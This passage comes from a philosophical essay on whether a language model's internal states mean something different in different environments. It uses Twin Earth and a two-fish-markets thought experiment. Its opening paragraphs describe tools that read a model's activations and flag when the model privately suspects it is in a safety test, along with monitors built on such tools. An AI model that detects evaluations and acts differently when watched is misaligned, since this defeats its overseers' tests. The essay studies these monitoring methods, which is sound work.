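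Researchers can change the situation and see whether the texts change as they should. For example, they expected the model to be more likely to suspect a test during actual safety tests than during ordinary use. The texts did mention tests more often during safety tests, even when the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, the method flagged only two, both of which were conversations about designing tests. These results are good evidence that the texts track something like suspicion, but they are not evidence about broad content, because none of the comparisons involves two models with matching activations and different surroundings.

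The verbalizer receives only the activations, so it would produce the same texts on Earth and Twin Earth, including the word "water". But these texts might still be correct on both planets. The verbalizer is a copy of the model, so if the model's word "water" inherited its reference from the books on its planet, the verbalizer's word did too. David Lewis, describing the task of interpreting a man called Karl, wanted Karl's beliefs expressed both in Karl's language and in ours. The verbalizer might express the model's beliefs in the model's own language without any information about its surroundings. Expressing them in our language is harder if externalism is true, because what the beliefs are about then depends partly on those surroundings.

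Anthropic now uses such methods for practical purposes. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more important to inspect activations directly. Tools that turn activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that run while people use the models, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

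### One model at two fish markets

Suppose a company installs copies of a model, with identical weights, at two fish markets, each with a camera above the sorting table. The model was trained on captioned pictures of mackerel. The first market sells mackerel, and the second sells a different species that looks the same and that local people also call "mackerel". For one morning, the two cameras happen to produce identical images, the users type identical messages, and all the activations match. A feature, M, becomes active at both markets, and the model writes, "There are six mackerel on the table."

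One difference could arise with the first image. If the model's state is about whatever is in front of its own camera, it is about a different table and different fish at each market. An internalist can accept this, just as they can accept that the twins who each think "I have a headache" are thinking about different people. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model would need a state whose function is to track whatever the camera is pointing at. Training with images might provide one, and what that state is about would then change whenever someone moved the camera.

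Whether M stands for a different *kind* of fish at the second market is more controversial. According to Chalmers, teleological theories look to the environment in which a system evolved or learned, while informational theories rely more on its current one. The main theories therefore give different answers:

| What gives M its content | What M stands for at the second market | When that could change |
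|---|---|---|
| A function from training | Mackerel, so the model has made a mistake | After further training that rewards M for tracking the local fish |
| Correlation with things in the current environment | The local fish | It has already changed, as soon as the second market counts as the current environment |
| The best interpretation of the model's behaviour in its present surroundings | Probably the local fish | Once there is enough behaviour to interpret |
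| Conceptual role | The same as at the first market | Not while the two systems match |

On Koch's view, what the word "mackerel" refers to in the output could change before what M refers to does. If the users at the second market establish that they are talking about the local fish, the model's word might refer to that fish until the chat ends.

Many externalists think that Adam's concept of water would gradually change if he stayed on Twin Earth long enough. The model's weights are fixed while it is in use, so any gradual change would have to happen outside them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a harness, the code around it that supplies its instructions, runs its tools and keeps track of its state. The harness at the second market might save notes about the local fish and show them to the model each day.

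Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, the whole system or some other part of it. If it belongs to the whole system, what the system represents could change over weeks while the weights stay the same. But once the notes at the two markets differ, the systems are no longer computational duplicates, so an internalist can attribute any difference in content to the notes.

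The company could also train each copy further on the results of its own sorting. If the two markets returned exactly the same scores, the copies would receive the same adjustments and remain identical. But at the second market, M would now persist because it helped to sort the local fish. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, M could then acquire a new function there, and the contents of the two copies could differ even though their weights were the same. The theory doesn't specify how much training this would take, or whether M ever had the function of tracking mackerel in particular. If its function was always to track fish that look like mackerel, then M has the same content at both markets, and the model was right at both from the start.
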